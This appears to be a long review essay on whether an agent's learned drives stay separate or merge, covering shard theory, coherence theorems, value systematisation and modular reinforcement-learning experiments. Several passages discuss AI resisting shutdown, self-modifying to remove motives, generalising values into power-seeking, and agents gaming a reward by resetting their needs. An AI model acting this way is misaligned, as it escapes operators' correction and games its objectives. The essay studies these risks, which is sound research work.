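That evidence does not show that pride and shame account for almost all disowned wants. A sleep-deprived man with eczema who scratches, and wishes he wouldn't because it makes him bleed, need not be ashamed. Byrnes does allow that some wants about wants come from ordinary reasoning about consequences. He has also changed his mind about how people disown wants. In *Valence & Liking / Admiring*, he compared a food snob who loves fine chocolate with a dieter who has an urge to eat it, and said that people draw the boundary of the self partly to think well of themselves. In May 2026 he marked that passage as one he no longer endorses. He now thinks people infer what they want from what they find themselves making plans for. This fits the tired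 person who says to hell with being his best self and goes to bed, since he regards the choice as his own even though it does him no credit.

Byrnes thinks social rewards depend partly on neurons that register whether someone is a friend or an enemy, but in the comments on *Social drives 2* he says that, to his knowledge, scientists have not yet found them.

He expects a brain-like AI to have few desires it wishes it didn't have, unless its programmers give it something like Approval Reward. Wanting to cure cancer makes a cure more likely, so an AI that wants a cure will usually also want to keep wanting it. It might have conflicting goals without being ashamed of either. An AI with Approval Reward could come to dislike its own motives. If it valued obeying the law but wished it didn't, it would have a reason to remove that motive by hacking into itself or steering its own learning. If it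 disliked obeying the law but wished it valued doing so, its designers would want it to succeed in changing.

### What weakness of will can reveal about innate drives

Having many innate signals does not make a person weak-willed. If an animal's hundred drives were all added into one reward, and that reward were discounted at a constant rate, the animal would never reverse a preference merely because a reward was closer in time. As the choice between 50 and 100 shows, someone with a single kind of reward can still break every resolution they make.

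Learning can also create conflict after the innate signals have merged. Rigoli (2021), in *The psychology of ultimate values*, models innate values such as food, pain and admiration as one variable, reward or punishment. The next level holds values that apply only in particular settings, and the top level holds an ultimate value, which the brain picks because it brings reward across many settings and then pursues for its own sake. In his example, Alexander the Great must choose between conquest, philosophy and luxury. In Rigoli's invented figures, conquest brings reward with a probability of 0.9 on the battlefield, 0.4 in the palace and 0.9 in the marketplace. The probabilities for luxury are 0.2, 0.6 and 0.3. If the three settings are equally common, conquest averages 0.73 and luxury 0.37, so Alexander devotes himself to conquest, even in the palace, where drinking would be more rewarding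 than rousing his nobles. Rigoli says the model can also give the present setting some influence. Alexander might then get drunk in the palace while believing that he ought to be planning a campaign, even though he learned the value of both luxury and conquest from a single pooled reward.

Experiments on weakness of will would reveal more about drives if they varied needs and delays separately. Experimenters could offer people a small reward now or a larger one later, in food and in money, then repeat the offers with the same delays when the people were hungry. If hunger reversed only the choices about food, a signal specific to food must have changed how people valued the options. Repeating this with thirst, loneliness and fear would give a rough list of the needs that can overturn a resolution. It still would not show whether each need has its own teaching signal, because a learner with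 one summed reward could behave the same way if it also registered the state of its body.

Disowned wants might reveal more about one drive, the drive for approval. If Byrnes is right, people who care little about approval should disown fewer of their wants, and should find it easier to say that they simply wanted the cigarette. His evidence is thin. He thinks the drive is very weak in many sociopaths, and he mentions one who says she doesn't really have a sense of self in the way that most people do.

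## Arguments over whether learned drives stay separate or merge

A smoker may crave cigarettes and wish he didn't. AI safety researchers disagree about how such conflicts would end in a mind that could keep changing itself. According to shard theory, rewards build many motivations, each active in situations like those where it formed. According to coherence arguments, an agent with conflicting motivations will lose things it wants, so it has a reason to merge them into one utility function. If an AI learned from many drives, a drive for kindness might survive as one motivation among several, or it might carry almost no weight in the merged utility function.

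### How a baby comes to want juice

Quintin Pope and Alex Turner set out shard theory in 2022. Like Byrnes, they assume that the cortex learns from scratch and builds a model of the world by predicting what will happen next, and that reward strengthens the mental activity that led to it. They use "value" for anything that influences a person's decisions in some situations, such as a liking for doughnuts.

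Suppose a hardwired circuit produces reward when a hungry baby tastes sugar. The baby grabs a pouch of apple juice in front of her and drinks. The reward strengthens whatever thoughts and reflexes were active, including one that makes her reach for a pouch in the middle of her view. She can't do anything about juice she can't see. Later she learns enough about rooms to represent a pouch behind her. She happens to turn round, the old reflex makes her grab the juice, and the reward now also strengthens turning round when she thinks there is juice behind her. Over many episodes, the reflexes connect with her knowledge of the world and start to influence plans with several steps. Pope and Turner call the whole collection of strengthened thoughts and reflexes a shard.

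The same baby develops other shards from other rewards. If she turned towards the juice, then towards a friendly adult, then back to the juice, she would reach neither, so learning favours settling on one plan. Pope and Turner describe the shards as bidding, meaning that the juice shard makes her more likely to adopt plans she expects to lead to juice. They don't think the shards are separate minds, and Turner guesses that even advanced shards share one model of the world. Neuroscientists describe a similar contest in the lamprey, a parasitic fish. Regions of its brain send signals for actions such as fleeing or building a nest, with strengths that vary with the circumstances, and the striatum lets the strongest signal through.

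In shard theory's example, a baby is thinking about a juice pouch when the reward arrives. She doesn't know she has a reward circuit, so she comes to want juice, not reward. If as an adult she considered wiring an electrode to that circuit, she would expect to drink less juice, and her learned drive for juice (her "juice shard") would count against the plan. Byrnes has much the same rule, that whichever thought is active gets the credit, but he draws a weaker conclusion. People have a concept of feeling good, so credit can attach to that as well, and some people are hedonists.

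Pope and Turner use the theory to explain why people care more about some strangers than others. Most people would ruin an expensive pair of shoes to save a child drowning in a pond, but few would send the price of the shoes to save a child far away. On their account, people were mostly rewarded for helping children face to face, so the motivation is strongest there. They also use the theory to explain why shoppers avoid the sweets aisle. An agent that weighed sweetness against health could decide just as well in front of the sweets, but a shopper whose craving depends on seeing them does better to stay away.

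Explanations like these are easy to construct after the fact. Pope and Turner admit they could not have predicted how many people would obey orders in Stanley Milgram's experiments, in which an authority figure told volunteers to give electric shocks to a stranger. They also found an experiment on pigeons that seems to contradict their explanation of the sunk cost fallacy, the tendency to persist with something because of what one has already put into it. When a reader asked how simple rewards could produce romantic jealousy, Turner said he didn't know.

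### Does the theory fit people?

An evolutionary psychologist argued in *The heritability of human values* (2022) that shard theory gives genes too small a role. Genetic differences account for about 40% of the variation in people's political values, for example. For intelligence, the figure rises from about 20% in infancy to about 80% in adulthood, whereas genetic influence should fade as people grow up if genes supplied only a few crude rewards and experience did the rest.

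Pope replied that shard theory concerns how genes influence values and does not predict a particular level of heritability, though it probably rules out extreme genetic determinism. His rough guess is that genes explain half the variation in a typical trait. Byrnes answered the point about age with a hypothetical person, Alice, whose innate reward function would make authoritarian ideas appeal to her, but who never hears any as a child. By adulthood she has met more people and read more books, so she is much more likely to have found the ideas that suit her. On this view, genetic influence should grow as people gain the chance to choose their surroundings. These replies answer the objection, but heritability can't count as evidence for the theory if the theory is compatible with such a wide range of results.

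First-time mothers are harder to explain. In many mammals, the hormones of pregnancy change the mother's brain so that she grooms and cares for her newborn at once, although nothing has ever rewarded her for doing so. Like that of the rats that suddenly approached the salt lever, her motivation can't have come from past reward. A version of shard theory in which every motivation grows from past reward can't explain either case. Byrnes can, because he thinks that the innate reward function changes during life, as when the sex drive increases at puberty, and that hardwired circuits respond directly to learned predictions.

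Critics also say that people plan across contexts far more than the theory suggests. Someone on a diet can see a carton of juice, remember the diet and drink water instead. If she has heard that strict diets are bad for her mood, she may change her mind again. She learned much of what guides her from other people rather than from her own rewards. Shard theorists reply that shards can learn to plan, which is how a shopper can learn to avoid the sweets aisle. But the more freely a shard can plan across situations, the less its context limits it, and the less the theory differs from the ordinary view that people weigh several considerations. One reader asked whether the theory predicts anything different from what we would expect of a single learned value network, like the one in the Go program AlphaGo. Such a network is also very sensitive to context. The question stays open unless someone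 finds separate, identifiable shards inside a network.

### Shards that bargain

David Udell's overview *Shard Theory* (2022) describes what might happen as shards become better planners. In one example, a student who dislikes her own selfish streak turns down the most prestigious law school because she expects it to make her more selfish. This would be puzzling if her utility function were fixed, since the extra money would help with her other goals. On Udell's account, her other shards use their current control over her choices to keep the selfish one from growing. Similarly, most people avoid heroin because they can see that taking it would make them neglect everything else they care about.

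Udell thinks shards are the brain's way of approximating a utility function. A full ranking of possible worlds would be far too big for a brain, so he thinks it uses a few shards instead, each standing for one term of the function. If the shards bargained perfectly, together they would act much as if they were maximising one blended utility function. If they bargained poorly, the result would look like a drinker who carefully avoids bars for weeks, then passes one and goes on a binge. Turner also guesses that a person's shards would settle on a single utility function, given enough reflection.

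Even the people who developed shard theory do not claim that motivations stay separate forever. Udell is optimistic about AI because he thinks partial success would be worth a great deal. If an AI had a few shards (learned drives) that cared about people among many strange ones, those shards could bargain for human interests when the AI merged its goals. But this assumes that a weak shard gets a share of the outcome. Udell also notes that capable shards can get around simpler ones that stand in their way, so a drive for kindness that never learned to plan might get nothing.

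### Going round in circles

The case for merging usually starts with a money pump, a series of trades that each look good to the agent but together leave it worse off. Byrnes suggests that one might work on some people with three prizes: five lovely plates, those five plus ten ugly ones, or five all-right plates. Offered the first two, they would choose the larger set because it has more plates. Offered the larger set or the all-right plates, they would choose the all-right plates because the average quality is higher. Offered the all-right plates or the lovely ones, they would choose the lovely ones.

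Suppose someone with these preferences owns the five lovely plates and will pay £1 to swap her plates for any set she prefers. She pays £1 for the bigger set, £1 to exchange it for the all-right plates and £1 to get the lovely plates back. She has lost £3 to end up with the plates she started with, and a dealer could repeat the same trades with her.

Nobody has run this exact experiment. One reader thought it made no sense to choose the acceptable plates over the bigger set, because the bigger set includes better ones. Byrnes replied that if the lovely plates were mixed with ten chipped ones of the same design, many people would see a single bad set. Each pair of prizes makes a different feature stand out, so context-bound motivation could easily produce a cycle like this one.

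A person whose preferences form a cycle can stop losing money by noticing the pattern after one round, or by foreseeing the whole sequence and refusing the first swap. Byrnes expects intelligent people and machines to get better at spotting such cycles, because anyone who removes them gets more of what they want overall. He compares this to traders who make prices more consistent by looking for bargains. This is a good argument against stable cycles in a capable agent, but an agent without cycles may still lack a utility function.

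### What the theorems prove

John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved that an agent's choices between gambles can be described as maximising the average value of some utility function if and only if its preferences meet four conditions:

- Completeness: for any two options, the agent prefers one or is indifferent between them.
- Transitivity: if it likes A at least as much as B, and B at least as much as C, it likes A at least as much as C.
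- Independence: if it prefers A to B, it also prefers a 30% chance of A to a 30% chance of B when the other 70% is the same in both cases. The same holds for any other percentage above zero and below 100.
- Continuity: if it prefers A to B and B to C, then some gamble between A and C is better than B, and another is worse.

Thornley (2023), in *There are no coherence theorems*, points out that this result has nothing to do with losing money. AI safety writers have often cited it and several other theorems as proof that an agent without a utility function will follow dominated strategies. A strategy is dominated if another one is better in some respect the agent cares about and worse in none. Thornley examined the theorems they usually cite and found that none of them proves that claim. Dutch book arguments, which involve sets of bets that guarantee a loss, restrict an agent's beliefs, not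 its preferences. The complete class theorem deals with dominated strategies, but it assumes completeness and transitivity.

In 2022 the philosopher Johan Gustafsson published money-pump arguments for completeness, transitivity, independence and continuity. His arguments for the last three assume completeness, so they depend on whether an agent's preferences have to be complete.

Thornley illustrates incomplete preferences with a choice between a Fabergé egg and a long-lost wedding album, where the agent prefers neither. If the agent were indifferent, adding a dollar to the egg would make it prefer the egg. If it still prefers neither with the dollar added, it has a preferential gap, which completeness rules out.

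A gap in preferences can lead to a loss. An agent with the egg and a dollar might swap them for the album, since it doesn't prefer what it has, and then swap the album for the egg alone, losing a dollar. Thornley's remedy is a policy of never choosing anything worse than an option the agent has already turned down. Once it has given up the egg and the dollar, it will not accept the egg alone, so it keeps the album. This doesn't go against its preferences, because it doesn't prefer the egg to the album. Thornley proves that the policy never requires the agent to act against its preferences if its strict preferences are transitive and it knows which trades are coming and can work backwards from them.

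Some readers thought that Thornley was attacking too narrow a definition of a coherence theorem. Some results do imply that an agent that avoids a certain kind of loss must be consistent in a certain way, and some writers may have meant only that. This objection doesn't affect his point about completeness. Bradley (2015), in *A Note on Incompleteness, Transitivity and Suzumura Consistency*, had already argued that rationality doesn't require complete preferences. He thinks it only requires avoiding cycles that include at least one definite preference, like the cycle with the plates.

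There may still be some pressure towards coherence. In *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, Grace (2021) argues against the view, which she attributes to Rohin Shah among others, that we can learn nothing from coherence arguments about whether advanced AI will pursue goals. AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* (2021) similarly concludes that there will be some pressure towards coherence, but that advanced AI need not be coherent. The strength of this pressure depends on how often an AI's inconsistencies cause it losses, and on whether its training or its own reasoning responds to those losses.

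### Drives that sign a contract

John Wentworth noted in *Why Subagents?* that the theorems differ in how they handle incomplete preferences. An agent with such preferences can be modeled as a committee of subagents that makes a change only if no member objects. According to *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* (Petersen, 2023), Wentworth and David Lorell have since argued that incomplete preferences lead agents into dominated strategies, because the subagents could do better by trading with one another until the whole agent behaved as if its preferences were complete.

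Suppose an agent has one subagent for food and one for water. Tomorrow it will be offered one of two trades, with equal probability: 1 portion of water for 5 of food, or 1 portion of food for 5 of water. The water subagent would veto the first trade and the food subagent the second, so the agent would gain nothing. If they agree today to accept whichever offer comes, each expects to gain 0.5 × 5 − 0.5 × 1 = 2 portions of its own good. The agent then behaves as if it wanted as many portions as possible of either kind.

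The exchange rate also has to stay the same in every situation. Suppose the agent refuses to give up 1 portion of water for 2 of food in the morning, and refuses to give up 1 portion of food for 1 of water in the evening. Accepting both trades would have left it with the same amount of water and one more portion of food. An agent that wastes nothing must therefore value water at the same rate all day, which means its subagents have merged into a single utility function.

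The contract has to hold when the offers arrive. If tomorrow's offer is food in exchange for water, the water subagent would be better off breaking the contract. Nobody has found a mechanism that would let one drive in a brain hold another to such an agreement. People make personal rules, as Ainslie describes, but the rules often fail. An AI that could edit its own code might be able to keep such agreements more reliably.

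Petersen denies that incomplete preferences make an agent follow dominated strategies. Under his rule, the agent compares whole plans, discards any that is worse than another and picks freely from the rest. In the example, it would discard the plan of refusing both offers, because accepting both is better for food and for water. It could still plan to accept only the food offer, which on average gains it 2.5 portions of food and loses it half a portion of water. That plan is neither better nor worse than accepting both offers, which gains 2 portions of each, because the agent has no exchange rate between food and water. The agent therefore avoids the waste without settling on a rate.

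Whichever plan the agent picks will still look as if it came from maximizing some utility function. An agent that accepted only the food offer would be acting as if food were worth more than five times as much as water. Petersen thinks this is harmless. He imagines a mule that can't compare a bale of hay with a bucket of water and sets off towards one of them at random. An observer can soon predict where the mule will end up, but that doesn't mean it preferred that option from the start.

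A comment under the article disputes this. One purpose of incomplete preferences is to build an AI that willingly shuts down when someone presses a button. If such an AI has no preference between a future in which someone presses the button and one in which nobody does, it might pick one when first switched on and then stop its operators from changing that choice. On this view, Petersen's rule only moves the merging to the moment the agent is switched on. The comment is right that safety depends on what the agent does after it has chosen a plan, because its initial lack of preference doesn't protect anyone if it chooses once and the choice becomes fixed.

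Petersen accepts that some gaps can close when agents discover options they had never thought of. But he proves that they can't all close if preferences and comparability are transitive. If the options fall into three groups, and the agent can compare options only within a group, it will always have at least three options between which it can choose freely, however many choices it faces. *Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice* (2025) applies the idea to shutdown, with agents that rank futures of the same length but have no preference between short and long ones. In this paper, an agent that lacks a preference between options chooses between them by chance. No single utility function can represent such an agent.

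### Merging by simplification

An agent might merge its values without ever losing a trade. *Value systematization* (Ngo, 2023) describes how an agent can come to see its old values as special cases of simpler, broader ones. Physicists similarly came to see Newton's mechanics as a special case of general relativity. The paper's clearest example in ethics is utilitarianism, whose followers start with much the same moral intuitions as other people and come to care mainly about total welfare.

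The agent has to balance simplicity against conservatism, Ngo's term for how closely it keeps to its existing values. Utilitarians care more about simplicity than most people do, so they accept conclusions that most people find repellent. People also systematise some values much more than others. They have argued for centuries about a consistent theory of justice but rarely feel the need for one about which foods they like.

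Ngo expects AI to start with a mixture of values that earned reward in training, such as obedience, curiosity and appearing trustworthy. At first these would mostly lead to acceptable behaviour, because extreme misbehaviour would conflict with many of them at once. But an AI that valued curiosity, getting access to more tools and stockpiling resources might come to see all three as ways of gaining power over the world. One that valued obedience and human morality might instead come to value doing what people would have wanted under ideal conditions. It would be hard to predict which would happen. The change might come late, as with a politician who promises to govern well but thinks seriously about what to do with power only after winning the election.

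Some forces work against merging. An AI might resist a new value that seemed alien to its existing ones. Brains have less capacity and less data than artificial networks, so AI may need simple values less than people do. For this reason, Ngo expects early advanced systems to hold on to their existing values more than people do. Values can also become narrower. An AI that wants resources might end up wanting only money if money is the only resource in its later training.

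One critic doubts that people who seem to have systematised their values really have. In his experience, many self-described thoroughgoing utilitarians seem to have a verbal part that fights their other motivations and sometimes suppresses them. If so, human moral philosophy is better evidence that people can merge their stated values than that they can merge their motivations.

### Why wants about the future are more dangerous

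People worry about merged goals because of instrumental convergence, the idea that agents with very different final goals will want many of the same means. Money, computing power and staying switched on are useful for curing diseases, making solar panels or proving theorems. An agent with any of these goals also has a reason to stop people from changing its goal, since a successor with a different goal would not pursue the original one.

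How far this applies depends on when the agent wants its results. Suppose an AI runs a factory that makes 10 solar panels a year. If it cares only about this year's panels, it makes 10. If it cares about the total over twenty years, it does better to spend the first year building a second factory and then make 20 a year, for a total of 380 instead of 200. If its operators shut it down after five years, it will have made only 80, so it also has a reason to prevent the shutdown. The more years it cares about, the more valuable extra resources and survival become.

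A want about present conduct works differently. An AI that wants to answer the question in front of it honestly gains nothing from a second factory, and lying to its operators to avoid being switched off would go against what it wants. The wording matters a great deal, though, because an AI that wanted as few lies as possible over the next twenty years might tell one today to prevent ten later. Present wants also carry some risk, because an AI with a hard task to finish today might want more computing power this afternoon.

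This explains why Ngo worries about values becoming broader as well as simpler. Curiosity about its current experiment gives an AI little reason to take over a laboratory, but a general desire for knowledge, wherever and whenever anyone could obtain it, gives it a much stronger reason. Whether an agent's wants about outcomes would outweigh its wants about conduct depends on how their scores combine.

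### One score for many kinds of thought

Byrnes's theory falls between the two sides. A single valence score decides whether a thought persists, so there are no separate drives that can each veto a plan. But a thought can be about an outcome, an action, a plan or what kind of person one is, so someone can like the idea of her children growing up happy and also like the idea of keeping a promise, whatever the consequences.

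He also thinks the brain does not firmly distinguish what people want for its own sake from what they want as a means. When he first had a smartphone, he took it out of his pocket to check Twitter. Later he did it without knowing why, much as the practised rats kept pressing a lever for food they no longer valued. A single score thus ends up favouring many separate habits and plans, just as a single reward did in the earlier example of the animal that chose differently in the woods and by the river.

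In 2021 Byrnes wrote that at any given moment, the planning part of such an agent looks like a utility maximiser whose utility function is roughly its current prediction of reward. Another part of the agent updates that prediction as rewards arrive, so the utility function keeps changing. The agent may also value the same outcome differently depending on how it thinks about that outcome.

He also argued then that we should expect inner conflict in a learner in a complicated world. No learner knows everything, so one entering a new area will have many partial patterns, each with a little evidence behind it, rather than a set of complete theories with a probability for each. Each pattern predicts only some things, and sometimes two of them contradict each other. Desires about a complicated world should form in the same piecemeal way, so he concluded that we should expect parts working against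 one another by default, and that this is perhaps inevitable. He added that the boundary between the AI and its surroundings is somewhat arbitrary. If the training process or feedback from people counts as part of the system, the system already contains parts that do not share the AI's current goals.

This fits with his later point that intelligent agents make their preferences more consistent. New conflicts appear whenever the agent learns about something new, and old ones disappear when it notices them. An agent could become fairly consistent in a familiar setting, then less so when it enters a new field. The argument from partial patterns is only an analogy, though, because reality corrects a wrong prediction, while nothing outside the agent has to correct a strange combination of wants.

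### What each view predicts

Not all of these writers discuss every case in the table. Where they don't, the entry gives what their argument implies.

| View | As the agent becomes more capable | As it reflects more | If it can modify itself |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shard theory (Udell) | Some shards learn to plan and bargain | They look for a common rule that suits each of them in its own contexts | The shards in control block changes that would strengthen a rival |
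| Merging by contract (Wentworth and Lorell) | It wastes fewer trades that would benefit all its subagents | The subagents agree on fixed weights | It can make the agreement binding |
| Lasting gaps (Thornley and Petersen) | It avoids losses by planning and by remembering what it turned down | Some gaps may close as it discovers new options, but not all | It has no need to fill the remaining gaps to avoid losses |
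| Systematisation (Ngo) | New situations prompt it to simplify and broaden its values | It absorbs old values into simpler ones, unless conservatism wins | It may write in the simpler values or protect the old ones |
| One score, mixed contents (Byrnes) | It meets new conflicts as it learns about new things | It removes the conflicts it notices | It mostly keeps its present wants, unless it has learned to disown some of them |

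Experiments can't overturn the theorems or Petersen's proofs, but they can test the premises that connect them to real agents. Shard theory depends on reward strengthening whatever was active at the time, in AI as well as in animals. The argument from contracts holds only if the parts of an agent can make binding agreements and know roughly what offers to expect. Thornley's argument applies only to agents that remember the options they have turned down, and even if such agents are possible, training might not produce them. Ngo's account depends on how strongly training favours simple values over existing ones, and Byrnes's on whether an agent notices old conflicts faster than it acquires new ones.

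An experimenter could test some of this by offering an AI the same pairs of options at successive stages of training. Fewer cycles like the one with the plates at later stages would be evidence of pressure towards consistency. To find out whether the AI's preferences were also becoming complete, the experimenter would have to find two options between which it wavered and slightly improve one. If the AI then always chose the improved option, it had been indifferent between the original two, but if it still wavered, its preferences had a gap.

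## Simulated agents with one learner or several

A programmer can build the same simulated animal with its drives merged or kept apart and test which version learns better. Nobody can do this with a real animal's brain. Dulberg and colleagues compared agents that had a separate learner for each of four resources with agents that had one learner and one combined reward. The agents with separate learners did better, although the comparison was less even than it looks.

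### Four needs on a grid

The agent lives on a grid with a different resource in each corner. It starts in the middle, moves one square at a time and senses only its own square and the ones next to it. It also senses four internal levels, which stand for things like blood sugar and body water. Each level rises by the amount of its resource on the square the agent steps onto, and falls by 0.004 on every step. The levels start at 0.5 and have set points of 5. The resources never run out, so an agent that stayed in one corner would overfill one level while the other three drained. The agent must learn during a single life of 30,000 steps.

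The single learner is a neural network that takes in everything the agent senses and estimates the value of each of the four possible moves. Its reward is the drop in the body's overall distance from its set points. The modular agent has four such networks, which all take in the same information, but each one's reward depends on only one of the body's levels. At every step the program adds up the four estimates for each move and picks the move with the highest total.

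Adding the networks' estimates can lead the agent to choose a compromise. Suppose the food network's estimates are 5 for north, 4 for east and 0 for west, the water network's are 0, 4 and 5, and the other two networks' are 0 for all three directions. The agent goes east, which has the highest total, 8, although neither the food network nor the water network rates it highest.

Learners of this kind usually need to make some random moves, or they settle for the first decent option they find. Dulberg and colleagues started their agents moving entirely at random, then lowered the proportion of random moves to 1% over anywhere from 1 to 10,000 steps. The single learner did better when this decrease took longer. The modular agent did about equally well regardless of the length, and with almost no random phase it matched or beat the best single learners.

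To test how the agents coped with a sudden change, they also fixed the fourth level at 20 halfway through the agent's life, far above anything the networks had encountered. In 50 runs of each design, the modular agents kept the other three levels steady. The single learners, which had overshot their set points at first and taken longer to settle, lost control of those levels and did not clearly recover.

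Their fuller study, *Having multiple selves helps learning agents explore and adapt* (2023), repeated the comparison in varied environments, including some that changed over time. The modular agents again explored without being made to and adapted better to change. They also kept balancing their needs well as the number of needs grew.

### Why separate learners might learn faster

One proposed cause is that each network has less to learn. If each of four levels could be in ten states, a single learner might face 10,000 combinations, while four learners that each tracked one level would have 40 states between them. With eight needs, the figures would be 100 million and 80. This would explain why the advantage lasts as the number of needs grows. But Dulberg and colleagues gave every network all four levels, so each one had to learn which to ignore. In *Modeling sensory-motor decisions in natural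 behavior*, each module has its own inputs and discount factor, so its problem is smaller from the start.

The other proposed cause is competition between the networks. When the food network steers the agent towards food, the water network gets experience of squares it would never have chosen. Dulberg and colleagues offer this as a hypothesis, but it doesn't fully explain why a single learner explores less. A single learner also has a reason to leave the food corner once its food level reaches the set point, since more food would then count against it. Its conflicting needs should therefore make it move around too.

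Learning from moves that another learner chose can also do harm. In *An Arbitration Control for an Ensemble of Diversified DQN variants*, Jang and Kim (2025) describe research on the "curse of diversity", in which the members of a group of learners do worse because they train mostly on one another's experience. To address this, they steered each piece of experience towards the learner whose predictions fitted it best. They combined five learning algorithms, gave more weight to whichever had recently made the smallest errors, and tested the group on 26 Atari games whose goals and randomness changed every 200,000 steps. The group had a win rate of 50.5%, compared with roughly 10% for a single agent that merged several of the same algorithms. All five learners had the same reward, so the gain came from different ways of learning and not from different needs.

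### Was the single learner a fair rival?

Dulberg and colleagues' comparison favored the single learner in some respects. Both agents had about 1.09 million parameters, the adjustable numbers in a network. The researchers searched for the settings that worked best for the single learner, then used them for the modular agent too.

The rewards were less evenly matched. For each separate network, the formula reduces to the change in the squared distance of its own level from the set point, whatever the other levels are. The single learner uses the earlier formula, with fourth powers and a square root, so a large problem with one need shrinks the reward for dealing with another.

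The effect becomes extreme in the test where one level was fixed at 15 above its set point, because 15⁴ is 50,625. Suppose the agent is also one unit short of food and eats one unit. The separate food network gets a reward of 1, while the single learner gets √50,626 − √50,625, or about 0.002. Dulberg and colleagues point out that the fixed level could no longer produce any reward of its own. By their formula, though, it would also have removed nearly all the reward for looking after the other three levels. A single learner that then neglected its food and water may simply have been responding to its reward. A fairer comparison would have given the single learner the plain sum of the four separate rewards, which the fixed level would not have affected.

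The modular agent also learned from four reward values at each step, while the single learner used only one. Testing a single network that predicts the four rewards separately, much like the reward-bases model of Millidge and colleagues, would show whether the modular agent's advantage comes from separate signals or separate learners. The brain could have separate signals without separate learners.

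The choice of discount factor may also have helped the modular agent. The single learner did best at 0.5, which makes a reward ten steps away worth about a thousandth of an immediate one. The main known weakness of separate learners is that each assumes it will control what happens later, which is why they passed up a melon worth 8 for a path they rated at 12 in total. With a discount factor of 0.5, the two learners' estimates for the path add up to 6, and the animal correctly takes the melon. With any factor above two-thirds, they add up to more than 8, and the animal passes up the melon again. The grid was therefore a poor test of this weakness.

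### From built-in modules to brains and capable AI

Even if the comparison were fair, a win for the separate learners would show only that separation can help. Dulberg and colleagues wrote the four learners into the program, so the experiment cannot show that evolution or training would produce them. In the mouse recordings, most of the dopamine neurons that responded to a cue for food also responded to one for water, which makes it doubtful that the brain has a complete learner for each need.

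The 2023 study suggests that its results may explain why people have long been described as having multiple selves, but the fit is loose. The planners and doers in economists' models differ in how far ahead they look, while in the 2022 experiment every network had the same discount factor. The researchers also judged both agents by one measure, the average distance of all the levels from their set points. The modular agent therefore did better at a single overall goal, and separate learners do not have to produce behaviour that looks divided. Dulberg and colleagues suggest that a further learner could adjust the weight of each drive, but that learner would need a reward of its own, which would bring back the question of what the agent as a whole is for.

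To test whether separate motivations can arise from a combined reward, researchers would have to leave the division of labour to training. *Insect-inspired modular architectures as inductive biases for reinforcement learning* (Staples, 2026) partly does this. Its agent searches a flat world for food while avoiding obstacles and a predator, and a single reward covers all three. Reaching food adds 10 to the reward, hitting an obstacle subtracts 10, and each step close to the predator subtracts at least 25. The network includes a sparse memory modelled on the fly's mushroom body and four controllers, called stabilise, avoid, approach and explore. Another part learns how much weight to give each controller's proposed movement.

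After training, one controller usually had almost all the weight at any moment. Staples measured how evenly the weight was spread with a score that averaged 0.046, compared with about 1.39 if the four controllers had shared it equally. But the training formula rewarded concentrating the weight, and the score would be just as low if the same controller always had most of it. Staples accepts that selective control doesn't guarantee good switching, and proposes encouraging different controllers to take over in different situations. So this is not yet a case of several motivations emerging from one reward.

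The modular design also outperformed two ordinary networks of similar size, with an average score of −2,799 over six training runs against −3,778 for the better of them. The gap is only about twice its standard error, and the modular agent's results varied more between runs. All the scores were also very poor, since an agent that drove straight into an obstacle would end the episode with a loss of little more than 10 if the predator was far away. *Inductive biases of neural network modularity in spatial navigation* gives somewhat better evidence for built-in structure. Its agents with a modular network for estimating values reached near-perfect accuracy sooner and varied less between runs, though the modules did not correspond to separate needs.

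Larger networks may not need designs that divide their work between tasks. McLean, Chatzaroulas and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning Enables Parameter Scaling*, trained a simulated robot arm on ten or fifty tasks, such as closing a door or pressing a button on a coffee machine. They compared several such designs with a plain network, which they widened until it had as many parameters. The plain network matched or beat the specialised ones, and making it even larger brought diminishing gains. Shrinking the part of the network that estimates values hurt performance badly, while shrinking the part that chooses actions made little difference.

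Dulberg and colleagues had already matched the sizes of their networks, so this result doesn't account for the gap they found, but it suggests that the gap could narrow if both agents grew. The robot had an easier problem in one respect, because it worked on one task at a time and its input included a label for the task, whereas an agent with needs has to work out which one to serve. Rerunning the grid experiment with networks of several sizes, or with more than 30,000 steps to learn, would be a more direct test. If separate learners lost their advantage, they would resemble the novelty reward that helped Sorg and colleagues' simulated bird only until it could plan far enough ahead, and a very capable AI would have less use for them.

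### Balancing needs that have limits

Rewarding an agent for getting food is different from rewarding it for being well fed. *Continuous Time Continuous Space Homeostatic Reinforcement Learning (CTCS-HRRL)* (2024) cites work by Yoshida and colleagues in which a simple reward for capturing food did not lead agents to keep their bodies in balance. In *From Homeostasis to Resource Sharing*, Pihlakas (2024) built grid worlds to test whether agents can keep such a balance. In one, an agent loses points for having too little or too much food or drink, and can also collect gold and silver without limit. Extra food does not make up for thirst, so an agent that pursues whatever is easiest to get will fail. The layouts differ between training and testing, so an agent can't succeed by memorising where things are.

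An agent can also balance its needs with a single planner if it attends to the most pressing one. Grimbly et al. (2026), in *Interoceptive Attention as Dynamic Homeostatic Prioritization in a Foraging Agent*, simulated agents that sensed hunger, thirst and suffocation imprecisely. All had the same planner and the same total precision to divide among their internal senses. An agent that concentrated its precision on its most pressing need had a survival score of 0.41, compared with 0.16 to 0.24 for one that divided it equally. An agent that concentrated on its least pressing need did worse still. The equal division wasted a quarter of the precision on a fourth sense that carried no information, which probably exaggerates the benefit of attention. Still, the result shows that a need can take priority without having its own learner.

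Language models can also fail to keep several needs in balance. In *BioBlue*, Pihlakas and Kuriakose (2025) asked two models to keep one or two numbers near their targets for 100 steps. Each number drifted down by an average of 1 per step, and the model could only add to it. The model earned 1 point for each unit it added, but once a number was more than 10 away from its target, the model lost 10 points for every unit of distance. The models saw each reward separately, along with the whole history of the task.

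The language models often behaved sensibly for tens of steps and then began pushing one number far above its target or ignoring the other. They could wait and add nothing when a single number was too high, but often failed to do this with two, although the numbers had no effect on each other. Pihlakas and Kuriakose suggest that some of this behavior, which looks like a collapse into pursuing one goal, may come from the models copying their own earlier moves. They tested only Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4o mini, small models from 2024, and the models were not training on these rewards, so the results are weak evidence of what a learner with several needs would come to want.

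Limits on each need don't prevent an agent from cheating. In *Satisfied, Not Solving* (2026), agents in rooms with keys and locked doors had three needs, for exploring, grasping and opening things. Each need started at 0.5 and could range from 0 to 1. The reward was the drop in the sum of the squared needs. The researchers added an action that reset all three needs to zero, and the agents learned to use it.

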